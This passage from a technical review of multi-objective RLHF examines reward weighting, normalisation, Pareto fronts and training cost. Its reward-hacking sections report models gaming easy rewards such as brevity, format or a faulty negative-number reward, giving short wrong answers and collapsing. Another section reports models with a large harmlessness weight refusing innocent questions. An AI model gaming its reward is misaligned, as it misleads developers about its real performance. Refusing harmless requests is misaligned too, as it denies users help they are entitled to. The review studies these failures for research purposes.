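| w = (0.5, 0.5), β = 0.2, helpfulness scores doubled | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| w = (0.5, 0.5), β = 0.2, each score divided by its standard deviation | 18.6% | 62.8% | 18.6% |
| w = (0.5, 0.5), β = 0.2, each score divided by its range | 27.4% | 45.2% | 27.4% |

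With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the model produces the helpful response, A, 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ and 51% of the time at $\beta = 1$, so the weight is not the share of responses that will be helpful. Equal increases in the weight also change behaviour by different amounts. At $\beta = 0.2$, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 increases A's share from 21% to 47%, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 increases A's share only from 95% to 98%.

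Doubling the helpfulness scores while leaving the weights alone makes A the most common response. This has the same effect as moving the weights to (2/3, 1/3) and cutting $\beta$ by a third. A weight can therefore be interpreted only together with the scale of its reward model and the value of $\beta$, and a reader can't predict the model's behaviour from a statement such as "we weighted helpfulness and harmlessness equally".

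Reward models differ in scale for reasons unrelated to the importance of their objectives. Bradley-Terry scores for two responses, for example, are further apart when more labelers agree on which is better. If 90% of them agree on which response is less harmful, the harmlessness scores differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If only 60% agree on which is more helpful, the helpfulness scores differ by about 0.4. Equal weights then give harmlessness more than five times as much influence in this comparison, only because labelers found it easier to judge. Scores can also have different units. Lee and colleagues, for example, combine Bradley-Terry scores for helpfulness with a humour score that is the raw output of a classifier that sorts text into humorous and not humorous.

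### The usual normalisations and what they assume

Developers try to remove arbitrary differences in scale by normalising the scores before applying the weights. In the three-response example, dividing by the range and dividing by the standard deviation both undo the doubling of the helpfulness scores, but they lead to different policies. With the same weights and the same $\beta$, B gets 45% of the probability after division by the range and 63% after division by the standard deviation. This is because the range is larger than the standard deviation, and dividing all scores by a larger number strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

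Min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so every reward runs from 0 to 1. It treats the step from the worst to the best response as equally valuable for every objective. Developers must know the range in advance, and one response with an extreme score can widen the range and shrink the differences between ordinary responses.

Dividing each objective's scores by their standard deviation under the reference model is less sensitive to extreme scores, but it assumes that a typical difference between responses matters equally for every objective. This assumption fails if, for example, the reference model is already harmless on nearly all prompts, because dividing by the small standard deviation then magnifies trivial differences in harmlessness.

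MO-GRPO recalculates each reward's standard deviation for every group of responses, so the units of a reward don't matter. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by any positive constant, or shifting it, leaves the order of the advantages unchanged. They also tested the method on a toy problem with 50 actions and three rewards. The rewards had nearly the same average for each action but very different amounts of random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. Dividing by the standard deviation was appropriate here because the spread was mostly noise. If a reward varies widely because some responses really are much better than others, the same division discards that information.

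The most drastic way to rescale scores is to replace them with ranks. Lee and colleagues replace each score with roughly the share of other responses in the batch that it beats. They don't need to know the range of the scores, but they lose most of the information about how large the differences are. They use ranks only to choose which weight vectors their adjustable model trains on next, and using min-max scores instead made little difference to the results.

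In GRPO, rewards with large scales dominate the divisor. *CorrGRPO* (2026) replaces that divisor with one calculated from the correlations between rewards, and leaves the summed reward unchanged. Because the new divisor applies to the whole sum, it doesn't change the ratio between the developer's weights or correct any imbalance in scale between the rewards.

These methods all fix an exchange rate between objectives, but they provide no way to tell whether it is right. A developer can check the rate by comparing pairs of responses that have the same weighted sum and judging whether they are equally good.

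### Fine-Grained RLHF: one weight, three kinds of answer

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of changing one weight. They trained question-answering models with a relevance weight of 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2 and kept the weights on factuality and completeness at 0.5 and 0.3. The relevance column shows the share of sub-sentences that its reward model classified as free of faults, and the factuality column shows the equivalent share of sentences. The completeness column shows an average score with no fixed range.

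| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.6 |

Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter. The share of sub-sentences flagged as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent fell from 58% to 36%, but the share of sentences flagged as factually wrong rose from 14% to 24%. The team argues that because the relevance model penalises background information, the policy copies less from the supplied passages and answers more directly, which makes it more likely to invent facts.

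The arithmetic of the weighted sum supports this. Suppose the model adds a true sentence of background with two sub-sentences that the relevance model marks as irrelevant. Ignoring completeness, the sentence changes the total reward by $0.5 - 2\times 0.4 = -0.3$ at the highest relevance weight, −0.1 at the middle one and +0.1 at the lowest. A small change in the weight can therefore determine whether adding the sentence raises or lowers the reward.

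Models trained with a lower relevance weight gave more detail when asked when the French joined the American Revolution. At a weight of 0.4, the answer described secret French shipments in 1775, the alliance of 1778 and later help from Spain and the Dutch Republic. At 0.3, it added that Britain declared war on France in March 1778, and at 0.2 it also named the two treaties that led to the declaration. Wu and colleagues read 30 sets of answers and found the same general pattern in 24 of them. This check matters because the scores in the table come from the same reward models used in training, which might have rewarded superficial features.

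They also removed one reward model at a time, which amounts to setting its weight to zero. On the development questions, the model trained on all three rewards scored 0.516 for relevance, 0.825 for factuality and 0.266 for completeness, and its answers had an average length of 102. Without the relevance reward, relevance fell to 0.249, while the average length rose to 179 and completeness to 0.742 because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, relevance rose to 0.716, but factuality dropped to 0.640, well below the 0.735 the model scored before reinforcement learning. Completeness also fell, to −0.177, although its weight had not changed. How well a model does on one objective depends on all the weights, so a developer can't tune them one at a time.

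Lee and colleagues found a case in which changing the weights had almost no effect. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for the quality of the summary and one for faithfulness to the post. With one choice of quality model, even separate MORLHF runs with different weights gave similar results. The two reward models ordered pairs of responses the same way 43.8% of the time, not far from the 50% expected by chance. For helpfulness and harmlessness the figure was about 26%, so those two reward models usually disagreed, and the weights determined the trade-off between them.

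### A large weight magnifies a reward model's mistakes

The formula for the ideal policy also shows how a reward model's weight changes the effect of its errors. If reward model $m$ overrates a response by $e_m$ points, the error multiplies the odds of that response by $\exp(w_m e_m/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.2$, an error of one point multiplies the odds by 1.6 if the weight is 0.1, by 12 if it is 0.5 and by 90 if it is 0.9. An error that goes unnoticed when the weights are balanced can therefore dominate the trained model's behaviour when the faulty reward model has most of the weight.

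Lee and colleagues found such a fault in 2026 when they trained models based on LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, the models refused to answer innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a different harmlessness model gave them low ones. When scored by models that weren't used in training, the models with a large harmlessness weight did worse on both harmlessness and helpfulness. Every method in the comparison had this problem, so it came from the reward model they shared rather than from any one training method.

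The likely cause is that much of the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF comes from conversations in which people tried to provoke a harmful answer, where a refusal is usually the better reply. A reward model trained on this data can learn that refusals are good in general. Lee and colleagues did not see the problem on BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts really are harmful, because refusing was the right response.

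Their figures on disagreement suggest that the fault also exaggerates the conflict between the two objectives. The helpfulness and harmlessness models agreed on 26.0% of pairs from HH-RLHF and 26.1% of pairs from BeaverTails. If the conflict came only from harmful requests, agreement should be higher on HH-RLHF, which contains many harmless requests. Part of the measured trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness may therefore come from the reward model. Developers who plan to use a large weight can look for such faults by scoring the results with a second reward model and by including prompts on which the objectives should not conflict.

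### Several rewards can limit over-optimisation or cause it

Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when training raises a model's reward but lowers the quality that the reward is meant to measure. A second reward model can help prevent this if it gives low scores to responses that exploit the first. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports this benefit for an image generator. Training on a single automatic check of image content soon produced pictures with simplified or missing backgrounds. Training on several rewards delayed such shortcuts and made them milder, but they could still take over in long runs. A KL penalty mainly slowed over-optimisation, since runs with and without it showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards.

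A second reward does harm when it is much easier to earn than the first. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to solve mathematics problems. They gave equal weight to a correct answer, the right format and a limited length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had begun to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. Over the whole of training, its average accuracy on three mathematics tests fell from 55.9% to 37.5%.

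Equal weights partly explain this result, because they give two points to a short, well-formatted wrong answer and only one to a long, badly formatted correct one. But the run also fell short of what was possible, since a method that shifted weight towards recently improved rewards did better on accuracy, format and length. Putting half the weight on accuracy and a quarter on each of the other rewards raised accuracy to 45.9%, still well below the untrained model's.

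*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a weight of 0.9 on correctness did not always help. One experiment added a reward for answers under 200 tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 48% of test problems within four attempts when trained only on correctness. When trained with equal weights on correctness and brevity, it solved 14%, and its answers averaged nine tokens. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, it solved 20%.

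Even a small weight on brevity can favour guessing over working through a problem. Suppose a model has probability $\rho$ of solving a problem by working through it at length, and its only alternative is a short guess that is almost certainly wrong. Working earns an average reward of $0.9\rho$, while guessing earns 0.1. The weighted sum therefore favours guessing whenever $\rho$ is below 1/9, and a better training algorithm would only make the model learn to guess sooner. GRPO makes this worse because its normalisation removes the effect of the weight in any group with no correct response.

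The safe weight also varies between models. In another experiment, Li and colleagues deliberately added a faulty reward for any answer that was a negative number. With a weight of 0.1 on this reward and 0.9 on the other, the 4-billion-parameter model did not exploit the fault and solved 62% of problems. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and solved 4%. For the smaller model, every weight on the faulty reward from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to collapse, and smaller weights only delayed it. Normalising each reward separately did not prevent the collapse.

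These results may not fully apply to standard MORLHF, which uses PPO and learned reward models. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with PPO and equal weights, accuracy ended at 54.3%, close to where it started. Only 53% of answers had the correct format, compared with 94% under GRPO, so PPO may just have moved the model more slowly in the same direction. They also trained models on learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise and fall together. Equal weights improved all three scores, and adjusting the weights during training added only about half a point on a 100-point scale. The danger seems greatest when one reward is both easy to earn and separate from what the developer mainly wants.

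In such cases, changing the form of the reward works better than changing its weight. Liu and colleagues recommend counting the easy reward only if the hard one passes a threshold. Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, so the total was no longer a weighted sum. Their 4-billion-parameter model then solved 58% of problems and averaged 175 tokens per answer, compared with 63% and 310 tokens after training on correctness alone.

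### How developers choose weights

Developers choose most weights by trial and error. Li and colleagues describe the combination of rewards as an engineering choice that developers tune for each project, and Wu and colleagues chose their default weights this way. Large developers also have to choose weights. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review of training methods, the developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 added a length-based reward to its main reward, with an explicit parameter for the length reward's weight.

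Equal weights are a common default, but choosing them is still a decision, and their effect depends on how the rewards are normalised. Researchers often avoid the decision by training models over a grid of weights. Zhou and colleagues state that they trained a set of models for people to choose from later, rather than looking for the best weights for any particular group.

Some newer methods let an algorithm set the weights during training. Yuan and colleagues give more weight to a reward if its average is lower than the others, if it fluctuates or if it has stopped improving. With GRPO, this raised average accuracy in the mathematics experiment to 60.7%, but only 70% of answers had the right format, compared with 94% under fixed equal weights. *SAW* (2026) reports that when a model learns to use software tools under equal weights, the correctness reward soon levels off while the format reward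 keeps changing, so it also adjusts the weights by stage of training. In the mathematics experiment, however, format was the easy part, so developers can't assume the same reward will always need more weight.

Automatic rules still depend on a judgement about what matters. The rule used by Yuan and colleagues gives an objective more weight when its score is low, which is sensible for accuracy but less so for an objective the developer is willing to sacrifice. They therefore let the developer set fixed priorities, which the rule then adjusts.

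In all of these projects, researchers or engineers set the weights or wrote the rule that sets them. Labelers shape the reward models, but nobody asks them how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. They would struggle to answer, because the points have no natural unit. People can more easily compare answers from models trained with different weights and say which they prefer, but someone has to train those models first.

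## Which trade-offs can a fixed weighted sum reach?

Before training several models for people to compare, a developer would want to know whether some weight vector can produce the best trade-off. The warning in many papers that weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front is mostly wrong for average rewards. For individual responses, there is a real limitation that no choice of weights can fix.

### Positive weights lead to the Pareto front

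Write $J_m(\pi)$ for the average score that policy $\pi$ earns from reward model $m$. Suppose $\pi$ maximises the weighted sum of these averages, all the weights are positive, and some other policy $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$. Then $\pi'$ does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one, say objective $k$. The weighted sums therefore differ by

$$\sum_m w_m\,[J_m(\pi') - J_m(\pi)] \;\ge\; w_k\,[J_k(\pi') - J_k(\pi)] \;>\; 0.$$

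The first step holds because no term in the sum is negative, and the second because $w_k$ is positive. But then $\pi'$ has a higher weighted sum than $\pi$, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ has the highest. So no policy dominates $\pi$.

If $w_k$ is zero, the last step fails. Suppose all the weight is on helpfulness, and the model can choose between responses that score (2, 0) and (2, 1.5) for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both have a weighted sum of 2, so the reward does not favour the second response, although it is just as helpful and much less harmful. The weaker guarantee that no policy beats $\pi$ on every objective at once still holds, because at least one objective has a positive weight and a gain there would raise the sum. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, states both results. Lee and colleagues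 point out that only the weaker one covers models trained with all the weight on one objective.

The KL penalty adds closeness to the reference model as another objective, with weight $\beta$. By the same proof, no policy equally close to the reference model dominates the trained one, though a policy further from it might.

### A balanced response that never wins

In the previous section's three-response example, the balanced response, B, scored 1.2 on both objectives. Here we replace B with a weaker balanced response, D, which scores 0.8 on both. Response A still scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and C scores the reverse. None of A, C and D dominates another.

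If helpfulness has weight $w$, the weighted sums are $2w$ for A, $2(1-w)$ for C and 0.8 for D. For any $w$, at least one of A and C scores 1 or more, so D never has the highest sum.

On a plot of harmlessness against helpfulness, responses with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means pushing the line outwards as far as it can go while still touching a response. D sits in a dent between A and C, so the last response the line touches is always A or C. A point on the front that maximises some weighted sum is called a supported point. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a chat interface for such problems, calls the remaining points unsupported and notes that weighted sums can miss them when the options are discrete or form a non-convex set.

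Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights provably fail to capture non-convex fronts. They consider the problem especially serious when language models are trained with reinforcement learning, because randomly generated responses make the relation between a model's parameters and its average rewards highly non-linear.

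### Random choice fills the dents

Language models usually sample their responses, so a model can give A half the time and C half the time. It then averages 1 on both objectives, which beats D's 0.8 on both. D is therefore not on the front of average rewards, and the weighted sum loses nothing on that front by missing D. D looks like a missed opportunity only if the model must give the same response every time.

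The same trick works for any two policies. For each prompt, toss a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$, and let $\pi_a$ write the whole response on heads and $\pi_b$ on tails. The combined policy $\pi'$ has average rewards

$$\mathbf{J}(\pi') = \alpha\,\mathbf{J}(\pi_a) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{J}(\pi_b).$$

Varying $\alpha$ reaches every point on the straight line between the two policies' averages, so the set of achievable averages is convex. Every boundary point of a convex set has a line through it, or a plane if there are more objectives, with the whole set on one side. At a Pareto-optimal point, this line corresponds to a weighted sum with no negative weights, so the point is supported. *Panacea* (2024), which trains a single model with adjustable weights, uses this proof to justify its weighted sums. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) likewise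 shows that the achievable returns in the decision problems it studies form a convex polytope, with the front on its boundary.

The combined policy gives each response the probability $\alpha\pi_a(y\mid x) + (1-\alpha)\pi_b(y\mid x)$. A sufficiently flexible language model could learn these probabilities directly, without flipping a coin.

*Panacea* extends the equation to rewards that include the KL penalty, but the equation is not quite right for them because mixing policies can reduce the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives A and C half the time each. A policy that always gives A has a KL divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, as does one that always gives C, but an even mix of the two has a divergence of zero. The mix therefore does better than the equation gives. The conclusion still holds, because the theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*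 only requires the set of achievable points to be convex after adding every point that is worse than an achievable one.

The argument about randomness and non-linearity is therefore unconvincing. Random responses make the set of achievable average rewards convex, and a non-linear relation between parameters and rewards need not make it non-convex. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and C otherwise. Its average helpfulness, $2\sigma(\theta)$, is an S-shaped function of $\theta$, but its achievable averages still form a straight line from (0, 2) to (2, 0). Non-linearity can make it harder for training to find the best policy, but that is separate from whether the set is convex.

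The experiments by Lu and colleagues don't show that fixed weights miss parts of the front either. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With GRPO, three fixed weightings averaged 83.0% to 83.6% accuracy and 831 to 861 tokens per response. A method that adjusted the weights during training reached 83.6% with 650 tokens. It also needed about nine fewer training steps to reach its best results, so its advantage may come from faster learning. If its weights settle and training converges, the final policy maximises a fixed weighted sum anyway.

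Some of the difference may also come from training settings or chance. In other GRPO runs with different settings, one of the same fixed weightings gave 701 tokens instead of 831. A second method in those runs multiplied all rewards in a training step by a common factor, which was larger if the previous step had extended the front. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and length fell from 701 to 619 tokens, even though GRPO's usual normalisation cancels any such factor.

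### When dents can remain

According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies can choose at random. If each policy must be deterministic, they can miss some, as they miss D. This matters for robots and other control systems, where people often prefer to deploy deterministic policies because random behaviour is unpredictable and makes quality hard to assure (Kanazawa and Gupta, *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

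A language model that always picks the most probable next token is deterministic too. But its rewards are averaged over many prompts, and it could give A-like answers to half of them and C-like answers to the other half. With thousands of similar prompts, it can come very close to any mix of A and C by changing the split, so the remaining dents are tiny.

A network's limited flexibility is a more serious concern. *Panacea* assumes that a language model can represent any distribution over responses. Lee and colleagues call convexity an idealisation for a single network, since a network that can imitate either of two policies may not be able to imitate their mix. Neither paper measures how large the resulting dents in the trade-off curve are. A developer who finds one could keep the models on either side of it and send each request to one of them at random. This produces the mix but requires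 hosting two models.

### Good averages without balanced answers

The even mix of A and C has good averages, but it never gives a balanced answer. Half of its answers are as harmful as A's, and the other half are as unhelpful as C's. The table compares the mix with two simpler policies.

| Policy | Average scores | Equal-weight sum | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
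| Always A | (2, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even mix of A and C | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always D | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns differ only in the order of the steps. Let $f$ be a function that turns a list of scores into one number, such as the minimum. A developer can average each score across responses and then apply $f$ to the averages, which gives $f(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}])$, or apply $f$ to each response's scores and then average the results, which gives $\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{r})]$. The mix scores highest on the first measure, and D scores highest on the second.

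For a weighted sum, the two measures are always equal, so MORLHF cannot favor balance within each answer. For example, the weighted sum gives the same value to an even mix of A and C as to a policy whose every answer scores (1, 1).

The right measure depends on the objective. Response length mostly matters through total cost, so a short answer to one person can offset a long answer to another. But refusing the next user's harmless question does not undo a dangerous answer, so the average over responses is often the wrong measure for harmlessness.

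A developer who wants balanced answers can use $\min(r_1, r_2)$ as the reward for each response. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a reference model that gives A, C and D equally often, the ideal policy then gives D 96% of the time, compared with 16% under an equal-weight sum.

The drawback is that the minimum depends on where each score has its zero point, which Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary. *Panacea* proves that with a weighted sum, shifting every score for a prompt by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. But with the minimum, if every harmlessness score rises by 2, A becomes (2, 2) and D becomes (0.8, 2.8), so A now has the highest minimum, although the labelers' preferences are the same. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, warn that if one reward is always lower than the others, it alone determines the result. They normalise the rewards against the reference model's responses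 before taking the minimum.

### What nonlinear aggregation adds

Some methods replace the weighted sum with a nonlinear function of the average rewards. MaxMin-RLHF, from 2024, maximises the lowest average, which seems quite different from maximising a weighted sum. However, Wang and colleagues show that the two are closely related. The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest possible weighted average, so the objective is

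$$\max_\pi \min_{\mathbf{w}} \big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big] = \min_{\mathbf{w}} \max_\pi \big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big].$$

A minimax theorem allows the swap because the bracket is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. The right-hand side is ordinary MORLHF at the least favourable weights. Max-min training therefore chooses the weights automatically, but MORLHF could reach any trade-off it reaches. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also turns the max-min problem into a search over weights. In the example, the least favourable weights are equal, so max-min training on the averages gives D no more often than an equal-weight sum does.

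Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, cover a wider range of functions. They aggregate the averages as

$$\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m J_m^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

where the $\alpha_m$ are importance weights. At $p=1$ this is the weighted sum, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The developer sets a target for the total, and the algorithm measures how far each average is from the nearest point that meets the target. The gaps become the weights for a new weighted-sum problem, and the process repeats. In theory, the final policy is an even mix of the policies from all the rounds, like the coin toss above. In their experiments, they ran seven rounds and combined separately trained models instead of training a new one each time.

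With $p = 0.5$ and equal importance for harmlessness and helpfulness, their method ended 0.015 from the target. Two methods that combine models by fixed weights ended 0.078 and 0.103 away, and reinforcement learning on the nonlinear reward ended 1.314 away. The last comparison is somewhat unfair, because that baseline appears to aggregate the scores of each response, while the test aggregates the averages. The baseline also sets negative scores to zero, which can remove the training signal. For harmlessness and humour, their method ended 0.720 from the target, barely closer than the better fixed-weight method at 0.723.

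On the lower of the two averages, the paper's method scored higher than max-min RLHF for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 versus −0.135) but lower for harmlessness and humour (1.097 versus 1.146). The paper nevertheless describes its method's performance as better overall.

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, tested nonlinear ways of combining a response's scores, which could in principle favour a response like D. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared responses on principles such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle. Williams then trained GPT-2-medium with PPO, combining the scores in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and the geometric mean. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, all seven resulting models beat one trained on a single preference model, but the differences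 among the seven were indistinguishable from noise.

The choice of function may still matter. Scores on several of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, and when scores rise and fall together, a weighted sum and a minimum favour similar responses. The judge also gave an overall verdict on each pair of responses, which may not show whether performance on one principle got worse.

Another option, Chebyshev scalarisation, minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With an ideal of (2, 2) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ for both A and C and $0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$ for D, so the method selects D. Kanazawa and Gupta note that this function can reach any part of a front but can't be used with the Bellman equation, on which many reinforcement learning algorithms depend. This matters less for language models that receive all their scores at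 the end, because the function turns those scores into one ordinary reward.

### Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced outcomes

Even if every trade-off on the front has a weight vector, a developer still has to find that vector. Training at evenly spaced weights, the obvious approach, often produces points that are very unevenly spaced along the front. The standard reference for this problem is *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997). *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization* (2019) repeats the warning but still describes weighted sums as well suited to a rough first approximation.

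The shape of the front causes this. A weight vector selects the point where the front has a matching slope. A nearly straight stretch has almost the same slope throughout, so a tiny change in the weights moves the outcome from one end to the other. At a sharp corner, a wide range of weights selects the same point. For example, when the helpfulness weight rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the eleven settings select only three of the four candidate models in the first section's table. Model D wins five times, B twice and A four times.

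The KL penalty smooths these jumps but does not make the spacing even. The table shows the ideal policy's averages for responses A, C and D, with $\beta = 0.2$ and equal reference probabilities.

| Helpfulness weight | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 1.66 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 1.91 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

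Two-thirds of the change happens between the first two rows, and the last three models are almost identical. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes the same tendency towards extreme solutions, and describes weighted sums as problematic when the shape of the front is not known in advance. A developer can train fewer models by starting with a few widely spaced weights and adding more only where neighbouring models differ a lot.

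### How much do the objectives conflict?

The weights hardly matter if one response can score highly on every objective. The table extends the earlier figures from Lee and colleagues on how often two reward models rank a pair of responses in the same order (50% is chance). The responses came from the supervised fine-tuned model, before any reinforcement learning. A rank correlation of −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings, and 0 would mean no relation.

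| Objectives | Dataset | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| Humour and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Summary quality (second reward model) and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.8% | −0.185 |

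When two scores are nearly unrelated, there is little to trade off, because some responses score well on both by chance and training can make those responses more common. If the scores are independent, one response in 100 is in the top tenth on both. With the negative correlation between harmlessness and helpfulness, fewer than one in 1,000 are, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

The last row is the summarisation case from the previous section, in which even separate MORLHF runs spread out only slightly. Lee and colleagues' adjustable model gave nearly identical summaries at every setting. With the first quality model, the results formed more of a front at almost the same agreement rate, so the agreement rate is only a rough guide to how much the weights will matter. Even there, many weight settings gave results that other settings dominated. Exact maximisation with positive weights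 can't produce dominated results, so imperfect training probably had as much influence as the weights.

Conflict between objectives also depends on the model. Lu and colleagues shortened Qwen3-8B's answers without reducing accuracy, but shortening answers from Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct consistently made them less accurate, and adjusting the weights during training helped little.

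Harmlessness and helpfulness conflict most in these measurements, so balanced responses are rare and the potential gain from alternating between extremes is largest. A plot of the two scores for each response would show this alternation as two separate clusters, which average scores can't reveal.

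## Why does each new weight setting need another costly training run?

A developer who wants a second trade-off from MORLHF has to train a second model. Some of the work from the first run can be reused, but the most compute-intensive part has to be repeated.

### What carries over to new weights

A training run with new weights can reuse the reward models, because the score for an objective does not depend on its weight. It can also reuse the human comparisons, prompts and reference model, but the total reward changes. For example, a response that scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness has a total reward of 1.6 with weights of (0.8, 0.2) and 0.4 with weights of (0.2, 0.8).

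A developer who kept the separate scores can easily recalculate the rewards of old responses, but most of those responses are the wrong ones to learn from. In the earlier example with three responses, A was helpful, C was harmless and B was balanced. At $\beta = 0.2$, the ideal policy gives C 0.2% of the time under weights of (0.8, 0.2) and 88% of the time under (0.2, 0.8). A thousand responses from the first model would include about two Cs, and each would have to count about 400 times to represent the new policy. A real model can write far more than three responses, so the ones that score highest under the new weights may not appear in the old data at all.

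PPO avoids this problem by training on responses the current policy generates. Each batch can change the policy only a little, and batches in Lee and colleagues' experiments have just 64 responses, so each new weight vector needs its own long series of batches.

The critic goes out of date too. A single critic predicts the old weighted total, so its predictions are wrong as soon as the weights change. Separate value heads for each reward work better at first, because a developer can combine their predictions with the new weights. But each head predicts the reward the old policy would go on to receive, so its predictions become less accurate as the policy changes.

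Starting the second run from the first run's policy can shorten it, as Li, Zhang and Wang found for neighbouring weights in their travelling salesman experiments. This is less promising when the weights change a lot. In the example, the reference model gives C a third of the time and the policy trained for helpfulness almost never does, so the reference model is the better starting point.

### Memory, time and tuning in one run

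A PPO run keeps the policy, the critic, the reference model and $M$ reward models in GPU memory. A frozen model stored in 16-bit numbers takes two bytes per parameter, or 14 GB for 7 billion parameters. Training the whole model with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 112 GB: two bytes for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter and eight for two running averages. The table adds up the memory for two objectives, assuming every model has 7 billion parameters.

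| Component | Full training | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 112 GB | 14.5 GB |
| Critic | 112 GB | shares the policy's copy |
| Reference model | 14 GB | shares the policy's copy |
| Two reward models | 28 GB | 28 GB |
| Total | 266 GB | 42.5 GB |

Full training would fill more than three 80 GB GPUs, even before counting the intermediate results that the models store while they process text.

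The last column shows the effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA can train a 4,096 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 4,096 matrix and add their product to the original. That requires about 0.5 million trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. If LoRA is applied to two such matrices in each of 32 layers, the model has about 34 million trainable parameters, and everything Adam needs for them fits in about half a gigabyte. Switching off the additions restores the reference model, so it needs no separate copy. The critic can be a small output layer on the policy.

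Reward models then take up most of the memory. LoRA does not shrink them, but using smaller reward models can save memory. Lee and colleagues scored helpfulness and harmlessness with models built on GPT-2 large, which has under a billion parameters and needs less than 2 GB. LoRA also reduces the storage needed for the finished models. One set of additions takes about 67 MB, so eleven weight settings need about 0.7 GB on top of the shared original, whereas eleven full models need 154 GB.

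LoRA's savings in time are much smaller. With or without it, the model needs a pass through all 7 billion parameters to generate each token, so a 128-token response takes 128 passes in sequence, while a reward model can process the finished response in one. During the update, LoRA skips computing gradients for the frozen parameters, which saves roughly a third of the arithmetic. Lee and colleagues' training set for BeaverTails has about 30,000 prompts, so using each prompt once for each of eleven weight settings means generating about 330,000 responses.

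Some runs also fail or need repeating. Zhou and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on language models as unstable, especially when the objectives conflict. Wang and colleagues tested only two values of $\beta$ because reinforcement learning was expensive. When Lee and colleagues varied the learning rate of two PPO-based methods, the fronts moved in or out and changed length.

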